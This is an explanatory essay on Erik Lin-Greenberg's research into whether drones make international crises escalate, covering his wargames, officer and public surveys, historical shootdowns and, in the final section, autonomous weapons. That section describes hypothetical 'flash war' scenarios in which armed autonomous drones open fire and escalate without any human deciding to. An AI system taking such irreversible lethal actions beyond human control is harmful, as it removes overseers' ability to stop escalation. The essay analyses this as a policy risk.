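# Erik Lin-Greenberg on Drones, Autonomous Weapons and Crisis Escalation

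## Why drones might calm a crisis or make it worse

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that drones lead states to use military force more often, but that a confrontation involving drones is less likely to grow into a wider war than a similar one involving crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg spent four years as an active-duty intelligence officer in the US Air Force. He is now a lieutenant colonel in the reserve and commands a squadron that provides targeting and geospatial analysis.

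He set out the claim in his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), tested its central part in an article, *Wargame of Drones* (2022), and developed it in a book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025). He summed up the expected result in the dissertation as "more, but milder conflicts."

A crisis, in this literature, is a confrontation between states that carries a risk of war but has not become a war. Escalation is either a rise in the intensity of a conflict (vertical escalation) or a widening of the area it affects (horizontal escalation). A government escalates vertically if it answers a border skirmish with air strikes, and also horizontally if it answers by attacking the rival's ships in a distant sea. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, rising from an "ostensible crisis" and diplomatic gestures to interstate war and beyond.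 Lin-Greenberg treats escalation as controlled when both sides stay on the low rungs. This is a modest standard, because two states could shoot down each other's drones every month and still meet it, as long as the clashes stayed local and did not turn into sustained fighting.

Whether a crisis escalates depends heavily on how each government interprets the other's actions. A government may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack and respond accordingly. Escalation that leaders did not intend is called inadvertent escalation, whether it results from an accident, a misreading or events that moved too fast for them to control.

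A drone has nobody on board, but people control it remotely, sometimes from thousands of miles away. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation excludes fully autonomous weapons from its definition of drones, so his argument is about machines whose operators still decide whether to fire.

### The danger of cheap force

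Long before drones became common, Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera argued that states use force more readily when technology leads them to expect few losses from attacking. A leader weighs what an operation might gain against the money, lives and political standing it might lose. Any weapon that reduces the expected losses will make some operations worth trying that were not before. In 2014 John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied this reasoning to drones, arguing that a leader who puts no pilots at risk meets less political resistance and may use force over matters that would never have justified sending people. This is a moral hazard, the insurance term for the carelessness of people who do not bear the full consequences of the risks they take.

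In a set of lecture slides, Kreps noted that the United States had carried out more than 500 strikes away from conventional battlefields since September 2001, and asked whether it would have sent special forces or piloted F-16s 500 times. The same incentive applies to governments that intervene in other countries' civil wars. An analysis in Lawfare argued that drones make such interventions cheaper and, more importantly, spare the intervening state the casualties that would make them unpopular.

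In a 2020 essay, republished in Al Majalla as *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, Jason Lyall argued that cheap armed drones tempt states to restart frozen conflicts, in which fighting has stopped without a settlement. That year Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh and used 1940s-era biplanes, rigged to fly by remote control, as bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars, which gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan attacked the radars with Israeli-made Harop drones. Azerbaijan lost 11 biplanes. Lyall also noted that a Turkish TB2 drone cost about $5 million, while a Russian S-400 air-defence system cost $300 million. Of the next ten countries that analysts expected to acquire armed drones, nine had long-running territorial disputes or internal wars.

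Lyall knew of the suggestion that states react mildly when they lose a drone, but it does little to rebut his argument. A government that restarts a frozen war has chosen to escalate before anyone shoots down a drone, and reacting mildly to later losses will not undo that choice. He did add that drones "do not cause conflict so much as they enable it."

Misreading is a separate danger. In a passage that Lin-Greenberg quotes, Michael Horowitz, Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann warned in 2016 that states' ambiguous policies on how to respond to a rival's drones could "lead to mutual misunderstandings and further escalation." One government may regard shooting down a drone as routine policing of its airspace, while the drone's owner regards it as an attack on its armed forces. It can also be hard to tell who launched a drone, so a victim may retaliate against the wrong state. In April 2026, according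 to Small Wars Journal (2026), analysts could not determine who had launched the drones that struck Oman and Saudi Arabia during the conflict with Iran. The candidates were Iran, the Houthi movement in Yemen, or a third party hoping to have the Houthis blamed.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* that drones could also steady some border disputes, because an aggressor that depends on surprise may give up its plan if it knows that drones will reveal it.

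### Three reasons for restraint

Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones create a moral hazard. He expects states that have them to fly reconnaissance missions and launch strikes they would otherwise forgo. The dissertation adds another source of friction, which he calls "amplified aggression": a state that expects little retaliation will fire more freely on a rival's drones than on the rival's crewed aircraft. He objects that theories that drones make force easier to use explain why leaders start using force but explain little about what follows. He gives three reasons why what follows should be milder.

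Drones can affect a crisis through the intelligence they gather. States sometimes fight because each misjudges what the other can do or means to do. Drones can watch a rival for many hours in places where a commander would hesitate to send a crew. They may show that the rival is weaker or less hostile than feared, or so strong that attacking it would be foolish. If a government strikes anyway, better information lets it choose a narrower target and do less incidental damage, which leaves the other side with less to avenge. But drone surveillance can also help an attacker, as when Azerbaijan used it to find Armenian positions and guide artillery fire onto them. Lin-Greenberg claims only that intelligence can temper escalation "under certain conditions," and much seems to depend on whether the government that receives it was looking for a reason to hold back.

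According to the summary of *The Remote Revolution*, a drone attack is also less of an affront to the target state's honour, which makes that state less likely to hit back hard. The dissertation similarly suggests that a drone crossing a border may seem a smaller violation of sovereignty than soldiers or a crewed aircraft.

This part of the argument is the most open to doubt because it depends on how the victim sees the attack. Lin-Greenberg recounts a Cold War wargame in which senior American officials, including Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, used small nuclear weapons, believing this would limit escalation. The Soviet team replied with a massive nuclear salvo. He also notes that the Pakistani Taliban tried to set off a car bomb in New York in 2010 in retaliation for American drone attacks. His theory chiefly covers contests between comparable states, not a militant group facing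 a superpower, but the episode still shows that drone attacks can provoke revenge.

The best-developed reason is that states retaliate less forcefully after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg calls this remote-controlled restraint. In *Wargame of Drones* he divides the motives for retaliation into two kinds.

Instrumental motives for retaliation concern its future effects. A government wants to prevent the next attack, so it destroys the missile battery responsible or threatens a harsher response. It also wants to protect its reputation for resolve, and its leaders want to avoid looking weak at home. Governments that reason this way tend to retaliate in proportion to the harm, since an excessive response invites another in return. If the harm was small, a small response or none is enough.

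Emotional motives are responses to past events, as when anger over a killing makes people want to punish and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Few people feel that way about a machine. Both motives should therefore be weaker after the loss of a drone, and the loss may fall below what the escalation scholar Richard Smoke called the "saliency criterion," the point at which an act seems to demand a response. A government can also ignore or disown a wrecked drone, whereas the capture of a pilot is public.

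Lin-Greenberg illustrates this with the 1960 crisis in which the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a planned summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. If the aircraft had been a drone, he told MIT News in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, "it's very likely the summit would have continued." Nobody can check that counterfactual, but his experiments come closer to a test. In the wargames described in *Game of Drones* (2019), teams that lost a drone generally avoided military retaliation.

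### New rungs on the ladder

In the book, Lin-Greenberg writes that uses of drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder." Suppose a government wants to watch a disputed island. Without drones, it must either stay away or send a crew. A drone gives it a step in between. The rival gains one too, because it can show its displeasure by shooting down a machine. The owner can then accept the loss, and both governments will have acted with hostility without killing anyone.

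Lin-Greenberg developed the idea more formally in *Evaluating Escalation* (*Journal of Politics*, 2023). He ranks actions on an escalation ladder by how physically present and visible a state's means are. He surveyed foreign policy experts from several countries and found that actions with more presence and visibility rank higher. On this view, a drone strike and a strike by a crewed aircraft could differ in how escalatory they are even if they do the same damage. He concluded that the widely used datasets of military disputes need finer categories.

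Extra steps on the escalation ladder give leaders more places to stop, but they also make the next step up look smaller, so they do not necessarily make a crisis safer. A government that would never have jumped from protest to air strikes might get there by way of surveillance flights, a shootdown and a limited drone raid. Which effect is stronger depends on how leaders behave and cannot be determined from the order of the steps.

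Lin-Greenberg limits his claim to cases where a drone replaces a crewed aircraft, and chiefly to crises between states of roughly equal military strength. He adds that repeated losses may end a state's restraint, especially if its fleet is small. The distinction between emotional and instrumental motives helps explain why. Losing twenty drones may cause no more grief than losing one, but it can leave a military unable to do its job, which restores the instrumental reason to retaliate.

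One objection is that leaders may send drones where little is at stake, and that the low stakes, rather than the drones, explain the calm. Lin-Greenberg replies that states also send drones where the stakes are high, citing China's flights over contested waters and US deployments to the Baltic region.

Cornell University Press advertises *The Remote Revolution* as conclusive proof that drones are far less destabilizing than commonly argued. Lin-Greenberg is more careful, calling his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and writing that the remote revolution "does not suggest that drones prevent war." Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann all endorsed the book for the publisher, so the disagreement is mostly about how to weigh the ways drones calm a crisis against the ways they make it worse.

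### Risk per incident and total risk

Lin-Greenberg predicts more incidents and a lower risk of escalation in each. Whether the world becomes safer depends on the number of incidents multiplied by the risk in each. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column assumes that incidents do not affect one another.

| Invented case | Incidents | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
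|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Drones, lower risk | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |
| Drones, higher risk | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | 70% |

In both drone cases, a single incident is far less dangerous than one involving a crewed aircraft, as remote-controlled restraint predicts. But when the risk per incident is 3%, the total risk is higher than it was with crewed aircraft. Because there are four times as many incidents, the total risk falls only if the risk per incident drops by more than three-quarters, to below 2.5%.

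Two of Lin-Greenberg's own caveats complicate the calculation. The table assumes that drones replace all ten crewed missions. If the 40 drone incidents are added to those ten, the expected number of escalations is 1.8 even at the lower risk. The table also holds the risk constant, but it may rise as patience runs out. If 30 incidents carry a 2% risk and the last ten carry 6%, the total is again 1.2. However, an escalation that begins with a lost drone might stop at a lower level than one that begins with dead airmen, and counting escalations doesn't capture that difference.

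A wargame that opens with a shootdown can help researchers estimate the risk that one incident will escalate, but not how many shootdowns will happen as drones spread. About 100 countries now have military drones, according to MIT News. So even good evidence of restraint after a shootdown doesn't show whether drones raise or lower the total risk of escalation.

### Who decides to use remote force

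If the number of operations matters this much, so do the institutions that authorize them. In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Lucas Schleusener accepts Lin-Greenberg's findings and concludes that drones weaken the restraint that public aversion to casualties places on democratic leaders. Oversight in the United States is also uneven. The armed services committees of Congress oversee military operations, while the intelligence committees oversee covert actions under tighter secrecy. After 2001, drone strikes moved between the two systems.

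Schleusener proposes four remedies:

- Congress would have to renew the authority for semiautonomous lethal operations every two years.
- Agencies would publish a certification on preventing civilian harm before deploying a new remote or AI-enabled system, and an independent inspector general would review it.
- A named person would take responsibility for every lethal action by a remote or autonomous system and leave a record of the reasoning.
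- The use of force against civilian vessels or non-state groups at sea would trigger public disclosure within a fixed time.

The proposals aim to "restore friction where political cost has diminished." They would mainly reduce the number of operations, but they might also increase the risk of each one. Part of the argument that drones encourage restraint is that governments can say nothing when they lose one, and a government that must explain its remote operations publicly will sometimes find that harder. Schleusener's disclosure rule limits this problem because it covers the use of force rather than the loss of drones. The reforms would also bind only the democracies that adopted them, so several states in Lin-Greenberg's examples, including China and Iran, would face no such check.

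## How officers and governments respond when a drone is shot down

The main evidence for remote-controlled restraint comes from wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the autumn of 2017. In his method, which he calls comparative wargaming, several teams of people with similar backgrounds play the same scenario at the same time, but he changes one detail for some teams. If the teams' plans differ, that detail is the most likely reason. Most wargames give every team the same information, which makes it hard to tell what caused a decision. It is also hard to tell in real crises, because nobody can replay one with a drone in place of a crewed aircraft.

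### The wargames

For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, from enlisted soldiers to an Army colonel, and assigned them at random to seven teams. Half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for its commander.

In the scenario, a fictional US ally called Dakastan is in a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. Katunian forces shoot down a US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died.

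All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. One drone team moved its flights back from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted condemnation at the United Nations, sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft weapons from the disputed area, and fighter escorts for later drones. It also threatened force if Katunia attacked again. A third chose a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert, and another reconnaissance flight. The last planned a show of force near the border. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg adds that this team had first agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down for fear of escalation.

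The crewed-aircraft teams also tried to limit their response. One chose to hit a single missile launcher from inside Dakastani airspace, and another chose to bomb military hangars, where it expected few casualties. The third planned to attack only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies.

Two drone teams left the wreckage, one would have asked Katunia to return it, and one would have recovered or destroyed it only "if easy." Two crewed-aircraft teams sent troops into Katunia for the remains, even though they knew this would escalate the crisis. The third crewed-aircraft team made a diplomatic request, partly because it assumed that Katunia had already removed the bodies.

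Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven teams are too few for ordinary statistics. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft games once in 35 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the contrast. The size of the effect is much less certain. If a third of all such teams would strike after losing a drone, four teams would still all decline about one time in five. Because the sample is small, he treats each game as a case study, following the discussion that led to the plan, and checks the result with a larger survey.

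### What the teams argued about

The drone teams joked about their loss. One Army officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" On a team that had lost a crew, the colonel said that "the gloves are off." But nobody spoke of reprisal or vengeance, which Lin-Greenberg thinks may reflect training in the law of armed conflict, and most of the discussion was about the future. All three crewed-aircraft teams, but no drone team, wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again. Members of the crewed-aircraft teams disagreed about how far to go. On the team that chose a single launcher as its target, one officer wanted to move forces into position and strike only if Katunia persisted, while another wanted to hit a whole company of missile sites or its command and control.

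Three of the four teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak, as did two of the three that lost a crew. This contradicted Lin-Greenberg's prediction that teams that lost a drone would care less about their country's reputation for resolve. The worried teams feared that Katunia would take silence as permission and might fire on a crewed aircraft next. Protests, escorts and threats satisfied them this time, but one team had promised to use force after a second attack, and the game ended before anyone had to decide whether to keep that promise.

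That limitation arises because the games had no live opponent. Lin-Greenberg left out an opposing team because having to judge the outcome of each exchange could have let his own expectations affect the results. He concedes that this made the games less realistic. He defines escalation as a process of action and reaction, but the games cover only the first step, since Katunia never responded to the strikes or tested the threats.

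The two aircraft also differed in price. A Predator cost just over $4 million and an MC-12 $17 million, and one participant joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire its older drones. More importantly, the crewed-aircraft teams were responding to four deaths, so the games cannot show what they would have done if the crew had survived.

### When the pilot survives

To find out, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar shootdown. Some read that the United States had lost a drone. Others read that it had lost a crewed aircraft and that the pilot had died, fallen into enemy hands or been rescued. They chose one of five responses, which he scored from 1 to 5:

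1. No action
2. A formal diplomatic protest
3. Economic sanctions
4. A show of military force
5. A limited air strike on the missile site

On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

The dissertation gives detailed figures for a survey of 78 officers with the same design, and for another of 1,609 members of the US public. In the public survey, Lin-Greenberg also varied the rival's military strength. In both, he compared a U-2 with a Global Hawk, a large and expensive drone, so the low price of a Predator cannot explain the results.

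| Loss | Officers: average response | Officers choosing an air strike | Public: average, strong rival | Public: average, weak rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 4.24 | 57% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 3.74 | 26% | 3.36 | 3.52 |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 3.68 | 32% | 3.18 | 3.27 |
| Drone | 3.11 | 21% | 2.50 | 2.64 |

The dissertation gives an average of 3.87 for officers who read that the pilot was rescued, but the responses it lists average 3.68, which is the figure used here.

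Among the public, about 70% of the gap between responses to losing a drone and losing a pilot remains when the pilot returns safely. Among the 78 officers, about half remains, but with roughly 20 officers in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The survey of 158 is better evidence on that point. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing on a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, even if the pilot returns safely. Respondents may also assume that crewed aircraft cost more.

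Some real crises fit this pattern. In February 2018, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after losing an F-16 whose pilot survived. Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University, in a review of *The Remote Revolution*, counts this among the book's best evidence. A year later, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes in response, though it had already bombed Pakistani territory before losing the jet.

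The officers in the survey were more willing than the wargame teams to use force over a drone. Four of the 19 officers who read about a lost drone chose an air strike, while none of the four teams did. This may be because people answering alone have no colleagues to talk them out of a strike.

### Shooting at a rival's drones

Lin-Greenberg says in the 2022 article that another wargame, reported in a supplement, supported his prediction of amplified aggression, meaning a greater willingness to fire on a rival's drones. His dissertation describes a game on the same question, played by the same seven teams that played the shootdown game.

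In that game, an armed Katunian aircraft has entered Dakastan, is not answering radio calls, and is 30 minutes from an airbase that US forces use. The aircraft was a crewed Su-25 attack jet for three teams and a CH-4 attack drone for four.

The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was defecting, was lost or had a broken radio. They sent fighters to intercept it and gave it repeated chances to leave. Two would have fired warning shots before considering anything stronger, and the third would have escorted it indefinitely unless it posed a direct threat. The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume hostile intent and skipped some of these steps. One planned to shoot it down if it approached a town or a base, and called the job a "turkey shoot." Only one of the four discussed whether shooting it down might escalate the crisis.

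A survey produced similar results. Among officers who read about an intruding drone, 51% would shoot it down, compared with 10% of those who read about a crewed aircraft. In a sample of 303 members of the public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

Players were more willing to shoot down drones partly because they expected mild retaliation, but there were other reasons. A fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots are useless if nobody is on board to see them, and some players cared more about whether the intruder was armed. Several players regarded killing the pilot as the main danger and said they would have shot down a drone much sooner, though none explicitly said that Katunia would reason as they did.

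These results support Lin-Greenberg's view that drones make clashes more frequent, but they weaken his case for restraint. Officers see more hostility in a drone than in an equally threatening crewed aircraft, so a drone's accidental incursion may be more likely to end in a shootdown. The side that shoots is also relying on the drone's owner not to retaliate. In one game a team threatened force if it lost a second drone, and in the other, teams were prepared to shoot down a drone with little hesitation. If teams with those two attitudes faced each other across a border, restraint might last for only one incident. Lin-Greenberg has not reported a game that follows this sequence to a second shootdown.

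### Respondents outside the US military

Before the wargames, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveyed Americans, Indians and a group of mostly American defence specialists for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. The researchers described a territorial dispute in which a rival shoots down an aircraft from the respondent's country, then asked whether respondents would approve of shooting down the rival's next military aircraft, crewed or not. Among 259 Americans, 64% approved if their country had lost a crewed aircraft, but only 23% if it had lost a drone.

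The 263 Indian respondents were also somewhat more willing to escalate over a crewed aircraft than over a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggested that long experience of clashes with Pakistan may have accustomed Indians to answering small attacks with force. This result fits poorly with Lin-Greenberg's theory, which should apply to rivals like India and Pakistan. However, both national samples came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and neither was representative. The 102 specialists from outside the United States gave answers similar to those of the American specialists.

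CNAS also found that people who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate over a lost drone, but the two groups did not differ over crewed aircraft. In the dissertation's surveys, officers were likewise more willing to escalate than the public. When a strong rival shot down a drone, 21% of officers chose an air strike, compared with 6% of the public.

Lin-Greenberg told Military Times in 2019 (*Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more*) that he had not run the games with foreign officers. He had met a retired Chinese officer who talked about casualties, drones and crewed aircraft much as Americans did, but one conversation is weak evidence. He ended the 2022 article by calling for games with foreign players and civilian officials. *Appendix C* of the book gives further survey data, and the other appendices cover a follow-on survey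 and a follow-on wargame on whether drones make military operations more frequent. When Lin-Greenberg spoke at Boston University in February 2026, the contrast between the drone teams and the crewed-aircraft teams was still central to his argument.

None of the players was an elected leader. Lin-Greenberg replies that officers draft the options leaders choose from, and that a junior officer's decision can create a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down a US aircraft without permission from Moscow and nearly provoked American air strikes. Elected leaders also answer to the public, which in his surveys made the same distinction between drones and crewed aircraft. But a president can reject officers' advice, so the players' choices need to be checked against historical cases.

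### What governments did

The closest real comparison comes from two Turkish shootdowns in 2015, which Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* calls "a grim A-B test." In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. In November Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions.

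The test was imperfect. Russia could plausibly deny owning the drone, but not a jet with a Russian crew. The jet was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, so Russia may have been reacting partly to the repetition. Because Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria, it could retaliate there without attacking Turkey.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. Inkstick Media concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, because some 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. His explanation closely matches Lin-Greenberg's theory. But the US government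 had also prepared the kind of military retaliation that all four drone teams rejected, and avoiding it depended on Trump's late decision.

Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator in 2012. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times in January 2019 that the United States sent "nasty diplomatic notes" and had F-22 fighters escort later flights. He was reassured that Iran had not gone on to attack crewed aircraft. Five months after the interview, Iran shot down the Global Hawk. His wargame on intruding aircraft would lead one to expect this, though the shootdown does not prove that the mild response in 2012 encouraged Iran.

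Governments do not always retaliate when a crew is killed. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US Navy reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. Washington assembled a large force but never struck. The United States was fighting in Vietnam and had good reason to avoid a second war in Asia. The 2019 crisis, in which no one died, also ended without air strikes.

Restraint of this kind was common. According to the dissertation, communist states shot down at least seven US reconnaissance aircraft between 1950 and 1960, with the loss of 76 service members. Washington usually responded only with stern diplomatic messages, sometimes because it lacked proof of an attack or did not want to admit that its aircraft had crossed a border, and sometimes because it feared a larger war. Real leaders were often more cautious than the three wargame teams that had lost a crew. If governments respond less forcefully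 to such losses than those teams did, using a drone instead of a crewed aircraft makes less difference than the games suggest.

In Lin-Greenberg's counterfactual about 1960, the U-2 is a drone and the Eisenhower–Khrushchev summit survives. This outcome depends on both governments keeping quiet. He told MIT News that the Soviet Union would have been too embarrassed to admit the intrusion, but his own research gives some reason to doubt this. Communist governments paraded the wreckage of American drones through their capitals, while Washington refused to acknowledge the losses. His shootdown wargame tests how the owner of a lost aircraft responds, but in 1960 the aggrieved government was the Soviet Union, which had shot the aircraft down. The wargame therefore provides no evidence about how Khrushchev would have responded to an intruding drone.

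Lin-Greenberg assigned the type of aircraft at random in his experiments and kept the stakes the same, so the results can't be explained by states sending drones only where little is at stake. For real crises, he answers that objection with examples of Chinese and US flights, and adds that no government can choose a safe confrontation by itself, because its rival decides whether to shoot. He also found that US officials during the Cold War often preferred drones for missions on which losing a crew could have caused a political crisis. If drones went to the more dangerous places, the calm that followed their loss is stronger evidence for his theory. But officials also sent crewed SR-71s over heavily defended territory, because they thought the aircraft flew too high and too fast for Soviet-built missiles to hit.

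## Whether the argument extends to weapons run by AI

In the cases described so far, the people who showed restraint had time to choose it and knew that the lost aircraft had no one aboard. The wargame teams had 30 minutes, and Trump called off the strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due. If software chooses the response, or if events move faster than officials can follow, people may not get the chance to decide that the loss of a machine is not worth fighting over.

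How far AI threatens Lin-Greenberg's argument depends on whether a person still approves each attack. An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some task, such as navigation or recognizing targets, but a person may still approve each attack, in which case Lin-Greenberg's reasoning changes little.

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lin-Greenberg asked whether air defences should treat an intruding autonomous drone as they would a crewed aircraft, and what should happen if a rival blames an attack on a flawed algorithm. He left both questions open, noting that law and military doctrine offer little guidance. In the same article, he extended the first half of his drone argument to autonomous weapons, arguing that because they put no personnel in danger, leaders may launch operations they would otherwise forgo. He did not claim that the resulting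 confrontations would stay small.

### Flash war

The best-known warning comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he called the danger a "flash war," after the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in stock markets.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 10% within minutes. Scharre recounts the regulators' first explanation in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS. A program completed a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, high-speed trading programs reacted, and prices collapsed. Others have disputed this account, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But according to most analyses, automated trading at least made the crash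 worse.

A military version might begin with two states sending armed autonomous drones to patrol a disputed border during a crisis. Scharre explains that states might want to do this because the drones risk no crew, react quickly and can defend themselves if the enemy jams their communications. One drone then finds a radar that fits its description of a legitimate target and destroys it, although its commanders wanted no shooting that day. The rival's drones return fire, which meets the first side's conditions for a wider attack, and its other drones join in. Each program is working as its designers intended, but nobody has tested the two together, because rivals do not share their software. By the time the officers on duty understand what is happening, they have losses in several places and cannot tell whether the other government ordered the attacks.

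More testing would not remove this problem. As the Arms Control Association argues in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, no one could fully rehearse or foresee how two adversaries' swarms would interact. Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly and were tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. War has no outside authority that can halt both sides, so each military would have to build a way to stop its own weapons, and would still have to worry that its rival's would keep firing.

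Competition makes it harder to go slowly. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this pressure could lead militaries to remove people from decisions even when uncomfortable doing so. He thinks machine warfare along an entire front may be several decades away. The border clash would require far less technology, perhaps only a few armed drones following a badly written rule.

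In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND's researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between governments, especially those meant to calm a crisis. That is a problem for Lin-Greenberg's account because some of his drone teams' moves were partly messages to the other side. One team moved its flights back from the border, and another asked for fighter escorts. A program that cannot read such messages might treat the withdrawal as an opening and the escorts as more targets. A single wargame can show how escalation might happen, but not how often it would happen with real forces.

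### Accidents and false readings

An autonomous weapon could also start a clash by making a mistake. Scharre compares several weapons that home in on radar. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into whichever radar it finds, but it can attack only once. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles.

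Launching a Harpy also differs from sending out a drone on patrol, because whoever launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, even without knowing which radar it will hit. A drone can go on patrol before any fighting starts, and Scharre warns that sending an autonomous one may hand over "the decision to initiate hostilities itself." Lin-Greenberg places drone patrols low on the escalation ladder, but if the drone is armed and autonomous, the same patrol may take the state several rungs higher without anyone deciding to escalate.

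Human approval doesn't always prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft also failed, and the operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. Nine days later, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the battery to "ready," not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically, and its missile killed a US Navy pilot. Army researchers found that Patriot operators suffered from automation bias, an uncritical trust in the machine's output. Still, people were able to stop the system before it shot down more friendly aircraft.

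Those two accidents made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the invasion, but a tiny share of the occasions when such accidents could have happened. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft. At a hypothetical rate of one wrongful shot per 100,000 encounters, a million encounters would produce about ten. If drones bring rivals into contact more often, as Lin-Greenberg expects, even very reliable autonomous weapons will have more chances to start a fight that nobody wanted. The errors may also come in batches, because thousands of drones running the same program could all make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are unlikely to do.

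Faulty warnings are dangerous even when no weapon acts on them directly. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models seem able to reason about the stakes and that developers can train them to be cautious. The objection has some force for a model that advises an officer like Petrov, but less for a small drone that has seconds to act and carries simpler software.

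### When AI steadies a crisis

Horowitz has written with Lin-Greenberg and worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He thinks both the alarm and the reassurance could prove right at different times. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) is mainly about nuclear forces. He calls a situation strategically stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, and he stresses that there is too little evidence for firm predictions.

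AI could create that pressure by helping a state track its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines. A government that feared losing them might plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, or give local commanders authority to launch. Faster conventional warfare could have the same effect if leaders feared losing before they had time to think. But Horowitz doubts that tracking will be easy, because the launchers can move while the attacker is passing on their location. And software that detects a launch sooner might give leaders more time to consider their response.

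Much depends on how far people trust the software. Horowitz expects trust in many technologies to go through three stages. At first, people think the technology works better than it does and stop looking for errors. Then accidents and disappointments make them trust it too little, so they may ignore a correct warning. With experience, their expectations come closer to its actual performance. The danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads a military to deploy software that still has serious faults.

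The appeal of automation also depends on how secure a government feels. One that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk using unreliable automation. North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may also see an advantage in forces that need fewer of them.

These conditions probably matter for conventional drones too, though Horowitz does not apply them to Lin-Greenberg's theory. A military that can tolerate losing some aircraft can wait for a person to approve each shot, but one that expects to lose its air force in the first hour has a strong reason to let software fire. If so, restraint would be least reliable where it is most needed, between rivals that fear losing their forces quickly.

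### Faster decisions and accidental wars

Lin-Greenberg himself warns about speed in the context of alliances. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* he describes a US exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship. A network automatically sent a reconnaissance platform to look more closely, and AI then selected a weapon and passed the target's details to a nearby destroyer. At that speed, allied governments with different interests would have little time to debate whether to fire.

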